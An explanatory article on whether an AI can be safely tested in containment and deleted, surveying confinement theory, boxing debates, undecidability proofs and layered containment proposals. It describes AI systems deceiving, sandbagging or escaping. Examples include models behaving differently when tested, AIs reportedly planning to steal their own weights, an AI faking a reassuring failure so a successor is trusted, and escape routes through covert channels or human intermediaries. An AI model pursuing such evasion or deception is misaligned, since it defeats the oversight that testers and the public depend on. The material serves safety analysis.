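# Can an AI be safely destroyed after testing, if any interaction gives it a channel to the outside world?

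## What testing an AI in isolation and then destroying it would involve

AI containment means running an AI system so that it can affect the outside world only through channels its operators have chosen. A channel is any route by which the AI's output can reach people or machines outside its test environment, such as a network cable or a sheet of paper that somebody carries out of the room. Older texts call the practice "boxing" or "confinement". In *AI Boxing (Containment)*, Bloom and Multicore describe the hope behind it, which is that an AI will be harmless as long as it stays physically isolated, even if its aims are unfriendly.

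One common proposal is for developers to build a powerful AI in isolation, test it there, and delete it if it turns out to be dangerous. If the isolation lasts throughout the test and the deletion is complete, its makers should lose only the money they spent on it. Critics answer that people can't learn anything from a test unless it lets some information out, and that deleting the AI doesn't remove that information from the outside world.

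Most of the dispute arises even in one of the simplest versions of the proposal. A laboratory wants a new drug and has an AI model that outperforms its chemists, but nobody can vouch for the model's aims. Staff run the model on an isolated computer that never connects to the internet, ask it to design a molecule that blocks a particular disease, write down the answer and delete the model.

### From training to deletion

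An AI has to be trained before it can be isolated and tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how this is done. Developers gather an immense number of examples from across the internet and run them through a neural network, a program made of layers of simple connected units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. When the network makes mistakes, the training software adjusts the weights. This stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. For the purposes of deletion, the result is a very large file of numbers. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, and erasing one copy leaves any others intact.

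Post-training follows. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the software adjusts it towards behaviour that scores well. At this stage the model may already be working as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. It can therefore be running code on its developers' machines well before it is finished and ready for testing. Isolating the model only after training would be too late, so a careful laboratory would isolate the training as well. OpenAI now sets security standards for both training and evaluation environments. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, the company also paused runs of its most advanced models in research clusters where those runs could execute code.

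Isolation usually starts with a sandbox, a restricted computing environment in which a program runs without access to the systems around it. A stricter laboratory adds an air gap, which means the computer has no network connection to the outside. Information first crosses this boundary when the staff type in the task. To get a useful molecule, they have to describe the disease, the drugs that have failed against it and the properties a good candidate needs. This gives the model information about what the staff want, in addition to what its training data contained about people and laboratories.

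Next, the laboratory takes the design out of isolation, as it set up the exercise to do. The model's written reasoning, the logs and information about how long the job took come out as by-products.

Someone then has to judge the result, a difficulty that general descriptions of the proposal tend to skip. In the drug case, a chemist can't tell from a new molecule's design alone whether it cures the disease and does nothing else. People have to make it, test it on cells and animals, and eventually give it to patients. Each of these steps carries the model's output further into the world before the laboratory fully knows what the molecule does.

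Testers judge the model, as distinct from the molecule, through evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. Almost every developer runs them, but according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. The model could still do something worse than anything testers find. In April 2025, OpenAI's evaluations reportedly missed how strongly its model GPT-4o tended to flatter and agree with users, and after release the model affirmed some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. Some models also show evaluation awareness, meaning they recognise that they are, or may be, in a test and behave accordingly. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, saw so much of this in Anthropic's Claude 4.6 that it concluded its tests could not provide reliable evidence about the model's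 alignment, meaning whether the model pursues the aims its developers intended. Finding dangerous behaviour is therefore a much stronger reason to delete a model than a clean result is to release one.

A mathematical proof would be better than a test, if anyone could supply one. Alfonseca and colleagues argued in 2021 that no general method can guarantee control of an AI, because it would also solve the halting problem, the provably unsolvable problem of determining whether any given program will ever stop. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes how widely that reasoning applies and finds that deciding whether an arbitrary machine is contained is not necessarily logically impossible. A proof may therefore be possible in principle, but it would need an exact description of the machine and of the property in question, and Fox calls certainty of this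 kind "a tremendously high bar".

The last step is to release the model or delete it. In practice, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes developers alternating between post-training and testing until the model meets their specifications, so the ordinary response to a bad result is more training. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which gives a company a strong reason to try repairing a model before destroying it. A developer may also use a model inside the company without ever offering it to the public. Even a deleted model can affect the world through the decision to delete it. If the laboratory deletes its model because the design looked suspicious and then trains a successor differently, the first model's output has shaped the second.

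### The confinement problem in computer security

Computer scientists worried about programs leaking information long before there were AIs that needed containing. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) gave the problem its name. It describes a customer who gives confidential data to a service, which is a program owned by someone else. A modern example is an online tax calculator, where the customer wants the calculation but doesn't want the program's owner to see the data. The confinement problem is how to run such a program so that it "cannot transmit information to any other program except its caller".

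A program that is forbidden to send messages can still leak information. It may leave data in a file for its owner to collect later, which Lampson classed as a storage channel. It may also misuse a legitimate channel, one that the designers intended. For example, the owner has to receive a bill, and the exact amount could encode something about the customer. Restricting the form of bills cuts this leak to a few bits or tens of bits (a bit is the answer to a single yes-or-no question), but eliminating it takes more drastic measures. The program may also use covert channels, which nobody meant to carry information. Lampson's example was the load a program puts on a shared computer, which other programs running there can observe.

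Total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program, would stop all of this. Lampson called that rule "quite impractical", because a program on a shared machine needs the operating system to do its work, and even innocuous requests to the operating system can leak information. Two more workable rules can replace it. Any program that the confined one calls must be either trustworthy or confined as well, and the customer, instead of the service, must determine what goes into the legitimate and covert channels. Under the second rule, the customer works out the bill and the service's owner can accept it or refuse the job, much as in industrial purchasing. Lampson thought that an operating system had a finite number of leaks and that designers could block them one by one, though he doubted that any rigorous method would find them all in a system of even moderate complexity. If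 blocking a covert channel is too demanding, the customer can instead accept some leakage and limit how much information the channel carries.

That fallback limits how much information gets out, but not how much harm the information can do. In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) points out that even a small amount can do great harm once the sender and receiver can reason about what is worth sending. An ordinary leaky program has no tendency to pick the most damaging fact in a customer's file, but two capable agents with enough shared background knowledge can pick it, and may need only one bit to convey it. His argument concerns confidential data and cooperating agents, but a short message can also do great harm in the drug laboratory. If the staff allow the model a single word, and that word decides which of two compounds goes into patients, the strict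 limit on information hardly reduces the risk to those patients.

In *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011, printed in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2012), Yampolskiy applied Lampson's confinement problem to AI. He defined the AI confinement problem as the challenge of restricting an AI to an environment from which it cannot exchange information with the outside, through legitimate or covert channels, without authorisation from whoever is in charge of the confinement. His later essay, *The AI containment problem*, gives a text terminal as an example of a legitimate channel.

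Both formulations exempt authorised output, which includes the drug design. Lampson's program may send anything to its caller, and Yampolskiy's AI may send anything its keepers have authorised. The laboratory is the caller, and it authorised the design. Lampson also noted that a service "may not perform as advertised" and so injure its customer, but he set this aside as having no general technical solution short of certifying the program. He added that a cheated customer at least has the wrong outputs as evidence. That is some comfort when the output is a tax calculation, but very little when it is a molecule whose fault appears only after years of use. A laboratory could solve Lampson's confinement problem perfectly, blocking every covert channel, and still receive a bad design as authorised output.

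### Stopping, erasing and undoing

"Destroying" a dangerous AI may mean stopping it while it runs, erasing every copy of it, or reversing what it has already done. Doing one of these does not ensure that the others can be done.

Stopping an AI means ending its processes or cutting the power. The drug laboratory has one computer and can unplug it. A large developer runs many jobs at once and needs a procedure. Under the one OpenAI announced in August 2026, eWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, a flagged process halts immediately if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. Software can do a lot in 30 minutes, and the procedure does nothing until an alert goes off. Halting a process also does not destroy the model, because its weights are still on the disk and anyone with access can start it again.

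To erase the model, the laboratory has to know where all the copies are. Training leaves intermediate versions behind, backup systems duplicate files automatically, and an outside evaluator may also hold the weights. The job looks manageable if the model has stayed on a single air-gapped machine and the laboratory has kept good records. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that once a developer has published a model's weights for download, nobody can recall it. The same report describes distillation, in which developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples, so a laboratory that deletes a model but keeps its outputs still has material that could pass some of the model's abilities to another.

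Undoing the model's effects is a different kind of problem, because the laboratory wants to keep some of them. It asked for a drug design so that the design would outlast the model. Suppose the staff stop the model within a second and wipe every copy. The structure of the molecule is still in a chemist's notebook, and perhaps in a flask or a patient. That is the benefit the laboratory wanted if the design is sound, but an unsound design would also survive the model's deletion. The staff could burn the notebook unread and be confident that nothing persists, but then they would have learned nothing about the drug or the model.

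### Where the two main views part

On one view, testing the AI already gives up the safety that deleting it should provide. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI too constrained to affect the world is safe but useless, and that using it for anything gives up that safety. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) accepts that containment is not a long-term solution, but defends it as a temporary way to test and develop AIs with more robust safety properties.

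Neither side believes an AI can be boxed permanently. They disagree about what can happen during a test of limited length, and one crux is how much information has to come out. A drug design contains a lot of information and is hard to check, whereas a pass mark on a set of known problems contains little and is easy to check, so a laboratory that could learn enough from pass marks would be in a much better position. The two sides also disagree about whether people would notice a doctored answer, or good behaviour put on for the test, before acting on it, and whether the barriers would hold against the particular AI being tested. The answers to all of these questions depend on how capable the AI is. The pessimistic argument is about superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Babcock and colleagues write about intelligent programs of all levels.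 They see a risk that the first human-level system will be unsafe, at least until researchers have studied and tested it. They want a container that could also hold something smarter than people, but see no reason to think existing sandboxing tools could do so.

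## The view that any useful test already lets the AI act on the world

On the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say people could easily keep an AI from affecting the world by burying its computers in a dozen metres of concrete and never letting anyone near them. They call such an AI "safe, but useless", because it couldn't hurt anybody but also couldn't cure cancer or invent anything, which are the kinds of things people build AIs to do.

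Yudkowsky and Soares are writing about putting an AI to work. The philosopher David Chalmers had made a similar point in 2010 about merely watching one. He imagined developers creating an AI inside a simulated world and letting nothing leak out, and he concluded that this would be either impossible or pointless. If an AI is to interest anybody, they have to be able to observe it, and whatever they observe has already left the simulation. A test is a form of observation, so the two points together make an argument against testing:

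1. An AI that cannot affect the world in any way is safe, but useless.
2. To learn or gain anything from the AI, people must let some of its output reach them and affect what they do.
3. An AI can use any channel through which it affects the world to do things that people don't want.
4. People cannot check a superintelligence's output well enough to be sure that it does what they asked for and nothing else.

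On this view, a useful test of a misaligned superintelligence already makes the box unsafe, and deleting the AI afterwards doesn't make it safe again.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the danger of a narrow channel with Alice, the only human the AI may talk to. Her colleagues hope to get miraculous new technology through her. Since no human could have invented it, Alice will have to carry out many steps that she doesn't fully understand. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the AI then has arms and legs, which are Alice's. In the drug laboratory, Alice is the chemist who makes the compound. However loyal and careful she is, the AI doesn't need to corrupt her, because her job is to follow its instructions. This point doesn't depend on a clever AI being able to talk its way past any guard, though readers often take the example that way. Yudkowsky and Soares think it probably could, and Yudkowsky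 once won a role-played escape game.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made a version of this argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), in reply to the engineer Eric Drexler. Drexler held that people could confine superhuman machines, examine their results and use them safely. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. One week for the masters would give the prisoner about 19,000 years to compose "helpful advice" that happens to set the prisoner free. The prisoner would need only human insight and enough time. However, the masters would have to follow the advice, and Drexler proposed that they examine it first.

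Yudkowsky and Soares think that examining it would fail. They compare the job to working out what a machine does when the advanced aliens who built it have a strong incentive to trick the inspectors. *AGI Ruin*, an essay by Yudkowsky on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that people can't tell from an AI's output alone whether its consequences will be good, because those consequences depend on a world that people don't fully understand. In Yudkowsky's example, people in the thirteenth century could have studied a correct design for an air conditioner and still not understood why the air came out cold, because the machine relies on physical laws they didn't know.

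They could have built one and felt the cold air. A laboratory can similarly test a molecule in trials. Trials work well for effects that show up quickly and where somebody thought to look, but badly for an effect that takes ten years to appear. A designer who knew how the trials worked could choose such a delayed effect.

### Why deletion may come too late

Deleting the AI prevents whatever it would have done next, which helps if a harmful plan depends on the AI continuing to answer Alice's questions and correct her mistakes. But a finished design, like the molecule in the chemist's notebook, remains after its author is gone, and Alice can keep building from it without the AI's help.

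An AI might even advance its goals by being deleted. In a passage from *Superintelligence* (2014), reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes an AI that calculates that if its programmers terminate it, they will build a somewhat different system with similar goals. It may be indifferent to its own termination, because its successor will pursue those goals. It might choose to malfunction in some interesting or reassuring way. The programmers would then shut it down, study the failure, believe they had learned something valuable and put more trust in the next system.

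This would take a lot of foresight, because the AI would have to predict what its makers would conclude from its failure and what they would build next. The successor would also have to share the AI's goals, which seems likely if the laboratory reuses its training methods and much less likely if it changes how it instils goals. An AI that cared mainly about its own survival would gain nothing. Bostrom offers the scenario as one of many strategies an advanced AI might consider, and he doesn't estimate how likely it is. Still, the possibility means a laboratory can't take an AI's calm acceptance of deletion as a sign that deletion is safe. It is also a reason for the laboratory to be suspicious of what it learns from a dramatic failure.

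Yudkowsky and Soares have a simpler worry, that nobody will order the AI's destruction in time. In *Can we just pull the plug?*, another page on the book's website, they argue that a smarter-than-human AI would have a strong incentive to hide its plans until it was too late to respond. By the time its operators noticed an escape attempt, it could already be running on computers they didn't control. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that developers would act on a warning. They write that when companies observed AIs planning to steal their own weights, they found reasons to dismiss each incident, such as the model's incompetence or the test's artificial set-up.

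Those reasons may have been correct each time, but they would no longer hold once a competent model did the same thing in a real setting. This is also a different kind of worry from the one about Alice. Better barriers might stop an AI from breaking out of containment and copying itself to other computers, but they wouldn't help with Alice, because her employers want the instructions to reach her.

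### The proof that no checking program works for every AI

A laboratory could use a program to examine an AI and its task and predict, before anything left the box, whether running the AI would hurt anyone. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) that no program can do this for every AI. They use "containment" more narrowly than most writers. For them, an AI is containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm people, and allows it to act otherwise. Their argument therefore rules out a perfect filter, but not sealing the AI in concrete, which would block harmless actions too.

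Their proof rests on the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can solve for every program and input. A perfect checker of harm, they argue, could do what Turing proved impossible:

1. Suppose the checker exists, and call it Harm. Given any program and any input, Harm always finishes, and it correctly answers whether running that program on that input would harm people.
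2. Take any program T and any input I. T runs in isolation, so it can't hurt anyone by itself.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, with two instructions. It runs T on I, and once T has finished, it does something that harms people.
4. If T stops, HaltHarm goes on to its second instruction and causes harm. If T runs for ever, HaltHarm never gets that far. HaltHarm is therefore harmful exactly when T stops.
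5. Give HaltHarm to the checker, without running it. The answer "harmful" means that T stops, and "harmless" means that T runs for ever.
6. Harm has now solved the halting problem for every T and I. Since no program can do that, Harm cannot exist.

To extend the proof from programs in general to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence can simulate any other program, that its input (the state of the world) can be arbitrarily complex, and that it has at least one harmful action available. It could then run the programs used in the proof, so no algorithm can decide for every input whether it will do harm.

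The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It concerns a single method that must be right every time, and it doesn't prevent anyone from settling a particular case. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate this with busy beavers, simple abstract machines that write as many symbols as a machine of their size can before stopping. No general procedure can recognise them all. It may still be possible to identify those of a fixed size, but the method has to become more complex without limit as the machines grow.

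Approximate methods also remain possible. Alfonseca and colleagues write that, at best, people would have to accept an error rate that is arbitrarily small but never zero. They concede that people already do this with ordinary software, since nobody can prove that opening an app won't set off a chain of events that ends in nuclear war. But the researchers say it isn't obvious that such practical confidence would extend to a superintelligence.

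A cautious laboratory has two further ways around the proof. It can use a checker that blocks whatever it can't clear. Such a checker need never pass a harmful program, but it would stop some harmless ones, and its practical value depends on how many useful programs get through. The laboratory can also set a time limit. Whether a program stops within an hour is decidable, because somebody can run it for an hour and see. Always switching the model off after an hour removes the endless computation on which the proof depends. The laboratory would still have to find out what the model's molecule does to a patient, which is difficult for reasons unrelated to the proof.

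### Programs built so that people can check them

Melo, Máximo and colleagues object in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025) that engineers don't have to check arbitrary programs if they can choose which programs to build. They accept that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, but argue that developers should assemble AIs from parts and operations already proved safe. A small set of proven parts can produce an unlimited number of systems. Melo and colleagues see their proposal as close to the work of Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who advocate building AI with mathematical guarantees from the start.

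The first property they want to guarantee is that the AI always stops. Many neural networks already have this property, since they perform a fixed number of additions and multiplications and then produce an answer. If the input also has a fixed length of L bits, somebody could in principle try all 2<sup>L</sup> inputs and have a "judge" program approve or reject each output. That makes the question decidable, but trying every input is infeasible in practice. Even a 300-bit input, about 40 characters of text, has about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> possible values.

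Melo and colleagues therefore prefer a filter. The judge checks each output as the model produces it, and the system replaces any rejected output with a harmless one that the judge has approved, so everything the combined system sends out satisfies the judge. For a network that estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat, the filter could simply force the answer to lie between 0 and 1.

For the drug laboratory, the filter would need a judge that could tell from a molecule's structure whether it will harm a patient. If the staff had such a judge, they would hardly need to worry about the model. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining this judge is the main practical difficulty, so their method replaces the problem of trusting an AI with that of specifying exactly what counts as a bad output. This is real progress for a tax calculation, but it leaves most of the problem unsolved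 for a medicine.

Agents create another difficulty. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, Melo and colleagues point out that a model that always stops can become part of a system that doesn't, if a developer runs it in a loop and feeds its results back in as new input. Agents work roughly this way. Even if a judge approves each answer, that doesn't guarantee what the whole loop will do. The researchers propose a counter or another built-in mechanism that forces the system into a final state after a limited number of steps. They write that this would make it possible to decide whether the system is aligned, but wouldn't guarantee that it is.

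Alfonseca and colleagues answered this kind of proposal in advance. Engineers verify restricted classes of programs, for instance in train scheduling, but a superintelligence would run unrestricted programs, have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as its input. They think this is unavoidable if people want help with epidemics, poverty and climate change. Their answer is persuasive for an AI that manages a country's response to an epidemic, but weaker for the drug laboratory's model, which takes in a description of a disease, outputs a molecule and needs no sensors.

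Roman Yampolskiy, who applied Lampson's confinement problem to AI, argues in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that people can't fully control a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He grants that they can verify a noughts-and-crosses program line by line and control it completely. He concentrates on the worst case because a solution there would also cover the easier ones, and because he expects technology to get there eventually. He also quotes Yudkowsky, who distinguished two meanings of "impossible", a mathematical proof and "I can't see any way to do that", and said he had only used the word in the second sense. So the strength of the argument about concrete and Alice depends on its premises and not on the theorem.

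### Which AIs the argument covers

The concrete works on any AI, weak or strong, but the claim that people can't check the output holds only for an AI that is better than they are at the task. Yudkowsky accepts this limit. *AGI Ruin* says that boxing "can only work on relatively weak AGIs", where an AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI with broad abilities comparable to a person's. He also agrees that people can learn a great deal from systems too weak to kill them. Chalmers likewise thought it was hopeless to confine an AI far beyond human level, but he thought it was reasonable to expect an early period in which people could observe simulated AIs without giving them control.

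The drug laboratory is somewhere in between. Even if its model isn't a superintelligence, it outperforms the chemists, so they can't fully check its reasoning about molecules. But to plant a flaw that survived the trials, the model would have to design a working drug, predict which tests people will run and find a harmful effect that none of those tests will detect. A model could be very good at designing drugs and poor at the other two tasks. The argument is therefore much stronger for an AI that surpasses people at nearly everything than for one that surpasses them only at chemistry.

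The claim that an AI can turn any channel against people matters mainly if the AI is misaligned. Yudkowsky and Soares's alien engineers are frightening because they want to trick the inspectors. A model with no such aim can still design a poisonous molecule by mistake, as human chemists do, but its mistakes won't be concentrated where inspectors are least likely to look. People can estimate from experience how often drug trials catch such mistakes, but they may not be able to do so for flaws chosen to pass the trials.

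The laboratory can't assume that its model is well-meaning, because it is running the test to find out. Supporters of the argument say that testing an aligned AI is safe but tells the laboratory little that it needed to know, while testing a misaligned superintelligence is too dangerous. This leaves out misaligned models that are too weak to exploit the test or too clumsy to hide their aims during it, which are safe to test and well worth catching. How much testing can achieve depends largely on how many dangerous models pass through such a stage, and on whether anyone tests them during it.

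### A one-word verdict and a new technology

A single word and the plans for a machine are both channels, but they give the AI very different amounts of choice, which the premise about channels ignores. A yes-or-no answer allows two possible messages, and the staff can think through both before they ask the question. If they would be content with either result, the worst a hostile answer can do is leave them with the less good of two acceptable outcomes. A page of 3,000 characters, at eight bits each, allows 2<sup>24,000</sup> messages, too many for anyone to think through in advance. The plans for a new technology are longer still, and people want them because they contain something nobody has thought of.

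Arbital's reference page *Boxed AI* states the problem more carefully than the premise does. It describes the problem as finding a channel that the AI can't use to manipulate its operators but that carries information important enough to change larger events. In its example, people choose a mathematical statement, the AI writes a proof, and a simple program checks every step and reports only whether the proof is valid. According to Arbital, it seems possible to get such reports out of a boxed AI safely, but nobody knows how to use them to save the world.

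An AI has since helped produce this kind of proof, though it was not confined to a box. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of computer code, MoveTheNeedle.news reported in *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), and two organisations endorsed it the next day. People can't read the proof, according to the headline of TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026), but computers can check it.

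So people can sometimes verify a result that they could not have found and can't follow. This is an exception to the premise that they can't check the output of something more capable than themselves. If the AI had been in a box, its keepers could have left all 17 million lines inside and let out only the word "valid". The AI could not have passed off a false proof if the checking program was sound, though it could have withheld a proof.

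Medicines have no such check, so the chemist is still in Alice's position. *AGI Ruin* goes further, arguing that no output of an AGI is both checkable by people and enough to save the world. Yudkowsky wants a "pivotal" use, one large enough to stop everybody else from building an AI that destroys the world. He notes that a sponge is very safe, but owning one doesn't stop a rival company from building such an AI. By Yudkowsky's standard, a cure for one disease and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis are both useless. They would still be useful to patients and mathematicians, and a laboratory that only wants to know whether its model is dangerous needs far less from a test than Yudkowsky needs from an AGI.

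Some writers have tried to meet even the demanding standard. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI*, a reply to Yudkowsky's essay, suggests giving a boxed AI problems that people can state mathematically and checking its answers with interactive proofs, in which a weak checker questions a powerful but untrusted prover and, with high probability, catches any false claim. The proposal needs a problem that is mathematically exact and important enough to change the world's prospects, and Arbital's page says nobody has found one.

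However, a short answer can still do harm, like the single word that decides which compound goes into patients. If the word is "pass", and a pass means that the company releases the model to the public, it opens every channel the company had kept shut. A one-word verdict limits the AI's influence only if the staff have also limited what they will do in response.

### What supporters of the argument would do instead

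Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that developers would have to build an AI that wants good outcomes. They think this could work in principle, but that boxing a misaligned AI and using it to produce good outcomes could not. *AGI Ruin* adds that developers can't learn to build such an AI by running a dangerously capable system, watching whether its outputs deceive or kill the operators, and correcting it. They would have to train for alignment at a level where even a misaligned system is harmless, and the alignment would then have to persist as the system became more capable. Yudkowsky expects many problems to appear only at the higher level. He thinks tests of weak systems are worth running, but that nobody can rehearse the most important step, the move to a dangerous level of capability.

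*AGI Ruin* also argues that if only the leading developers declined to build such systems, this would just delay the danger unless progress in both computer hardware and software stopped worldwide. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a more reckless competitor to overtake any company that boxes its AI tightly, and they point out that developers are already connecting their AIs to the internet.

Others who distrust boxes draw different conclusions. Yampolskiy has held that an AI should never leave confinement. In his 2020 paper he calls confinement and similar limits temporary measures at best, and says control over an AI's motives probably has to be part of its design. He expects even this to yield only "safer AI", which he considers insufficient where human extinction is at stake. Vinge thought laws against superhuman machines would just ensure that somebody else built them first. He wanted researchers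 to put more effort into using computers to extend human intelligence, for example by having people and machines work on problems together, so that people would become more capable along with their tools.

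## The view that containment can make testing safe enough

Yudkowsky and Soares want developers to build an AI that wants good outcomes and therefore needs no box. People who defend containment can share that goal. Babcock and colleagues name two properties that would make containment unnecessary: value learning, where an AI learns what people value and promotes it, and corrigibility, where it helps its makers find and fix its faults, or at least doesn't resist them. But based on experience with software, they think developers are very unlikely to get these right on the first try. If a laboratory needs ten attempts, it will build nine flawed AIs first, and it has to run each one to learn what is wrong with it.

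On this view, containment is a matter of degree. A box only has to hold the particular AI inside it until the test is over, and a better box lets researchers test a more capable AI at the same risk.

A year earlier, the same researchers explained in *The AGI Containment Problem* why even a harmless-looking test might need a box (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016). They imagine an AI whose only aim is a high score in the video game *Super Mario Brothers*. Human players have found bugs that let them skip levels, and the AI would have no reason to treat using a bug differently from running or jumping. If exploiting one flaw raised its score, it would look for others, perhaps in the software that runs the game. It might end up on the server, where it could discover the internet and other copies of the game with low scores.

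The researchers expect many AIs under test to develop similar aims. An AI that knows about the test will probably want to pass, even if it lacks the property the testers are looking for, and it may want to control the test environment. This makes testing circular, because the tests that would show whether testing is safe may themselves be unsafe. The researchers propose to solve this problem by building the container first.

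### What a test container has to do

Babcock and colleagues set six requirements:

- The container blocks channels that the developers didn't intend, including information left over from an earlier test.
- It protects the logs, so that staff see what the AI actually computed and not what the AI would like them to see.
- It supports reliable checks, or tripwires, which shut the AI down if something looks wrong. The AI can't remove these or study them in detail.
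- It makes tests reproducible. Staff can run the AI again on the same inputs and get the same result.
- It allows a secure reset, which returns the hardware to a clean state after each test.
- It keeps simultaneous tests from communicating with each other.

An air gap removes many unintended channels, but it doesn't protect the logs or clean the hardware. The drug laboratory could keep its computer off the internet and still read a false log. Deleting the model without a secure reset might also leave something behind on the machine.

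In 2016 no available software met all six requirements, though the researchers believed that existing techniques and a few new components could meet them. The following year they searched a public database of software flaws and found critical vulnerabilities, all discovered within the previous two years, in every major sandboxing product they looked at.

They therefore proposed several different kinds of barriers, one around another. The AI has to break the inner barriers before it can attack the outer ones, and the alarms sit in the outer layers, where it can't easily find them. To escape, it would have to get through every barrier unnoticed, while the staff need to notice only one attempt, provided they then act. Babcock and colleagues worry that developers would ignore or disable a tripwire that had raised too many false alarms.

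In their scheme, the burden on developers matters as much as the strength of the containment. Light containment, such as a firewall or an ordinary sandbox, is about as much trouble for developers as adopting a new piece of software. Medium containment noticeably slows the work. It might include outside supervisors who watch each run and practise with drills, or a rule that the AI can't accumulate information about its researchers from one run to the next. Heavy containment severely limits how people can use the AI, for instance by allowing it only a few yes-or-no answers. Babcock and colleagues expect that a company in a race would refuse heavy containment because it would fall behind, but that a responsible one might accept the medium kind. If companies used only the medium kind, it would protect people better than the heavy kind, despite being weaker.

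Researchers writing about containment in 2017 counted on controlling everything a contained AI learns from, so that they could keep books on psychology and computer security away from it. That advantage has largely gone, because a model trained on internet text already knows a great deal about both subjects before its first test. Even then, they saw a conflict, since an AI has to learn about human preferences in order to share them, and the same knowledge would help it manipulate people.

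They did not extend their confidence to superintelligence, and thought light containment unlikely to be enough for one.

### Limits that bind any intelligence

Vermeer and Heitzenrater (2025), two researchers at the American policy institute RAND, are more hopeful about the hardest case, a superintelligence. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, they hypothesize that reliable safeguards are feasible because even a superintelligence must obey the limits of computation, information theory and physics, and engineers can base safeguards on those limits.

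Vermeer and Heitzenrater borrow their method from computer security. Engineers in that field start with primitives, which are building blocks grounded in mathematics or physics, and combine them through protocols. Practices keep the resulting system usable by people. A threat model defines what an attacker can do, and security is judged against that definition. Vermeer and Heitzenrater want to treat a superintelligence as another, extremely demanding threat model.

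Their example has two people, Alice and Bob, who want to exchange a message that an AI called AIvan is trying to intercept. (This Alice has nothing to do with the one who carries out an AI's instructions.) AIvan starts with the ability to discover stored encryption keys, and grows more capable until it can invent new physics. The defenders add protection as it does:

1. They move their keys offline, where AIvan can't reach them over a network.
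2. They put their equipment inside a Faraday shield, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.
3. They switch to post-quantum encryption, which mathematicians have designed to resist quantum computers.
4. They use a one-time pad, a truly random key as long as the message, which they never use again.

The last step, the one-time pad, is secure for a different reason than post-quantum encryption, the step before it. Post-quantum encryption relies on calculations that seem too long for any computer to finish, but nobody has proved that there is no shortcut, and a superintelligence might find one. With a one-time pad, more intelligence doesn't help, because the scrambled text on its own doesn't contain the answer. Suppose AIvan intercepts five scrambled letters. One key turns them into "tonic", and another, equally likely, turns them into "toxic". Every other five-letter word also has a key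 that produces it, so AIvan learns only the length of the message.

But somebody has to make the pad, deliver it to Bob and guard it, and AIvan can go after that person instead. Vermeer and Heitzenrater discuss persuasion separately, and they don't claim that their layers are invulnerable. Each layer makes AIvan use more time, computing power or energy, and gives the defenders a better chance of noticing. They write that such safeguards might "deny, delay, and expose" hostile actions, but concede that perfect containment may never exist. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* still lists as an open question what practical safeguards, "if any", could constrain a superintelligent system.

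Critics reply that the threat is faster and larger than the RAND argument assumes. Human attackers have already defeated some of the safeguards it relies on, including air gaps. Engineers would need years to review and strengthen their defences, which is too long if an AI's abilities grow within months. The RAND report is also about protecting infrastructure from a hostile AI, and a country has far more to protect than Alice and Bob do, including power stations, water supplies and weapons. A superintelligence might need only one that the defenders neglected, or might attack in a way that none of them had thought of.

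The point about scale is much weaker against a laboratory, which has one building to defend. The point about speed still applies, because a laboratory that reviews its box once a year may have a far stronger model in it by the next review. Neither side's example covers whether the AI's message can be trusted. Alice and Bob never have to believe anything AIvan tells them, whereas the drug laboratory wants to use the AI's message. Encryption could keep the model away from the laboratory's other files, but it wouldn't help a chemist judge whether the molecule is sound.

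### Four levels of defence, as in a nuclear plant

*Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021) models an AI box on a nuclear power plant, where engineers also have to run something useful that could get out of control. It groups more than 50 containment ideas into four levels.

The first level is safe design. Most commercial reactors use fuel with too little of the reactive kind of uranium to explode like a bomb, and an AI could similarly be designed to halt or report an error whenever something goes wrong. At the second level, instruments detect a runaway reaction and shut the reactor down, as monitors would shut down an AI that began to improve itself or work against its operators. The third level is a physical barrier, which is a concrete building for the reactor and isolation from the outside world for the AI. The outermost level is the response to an escape. A nuclear plant has an exclusion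 zone and iodine tablets, and an AI developer would need some way to stop an escaped AI.

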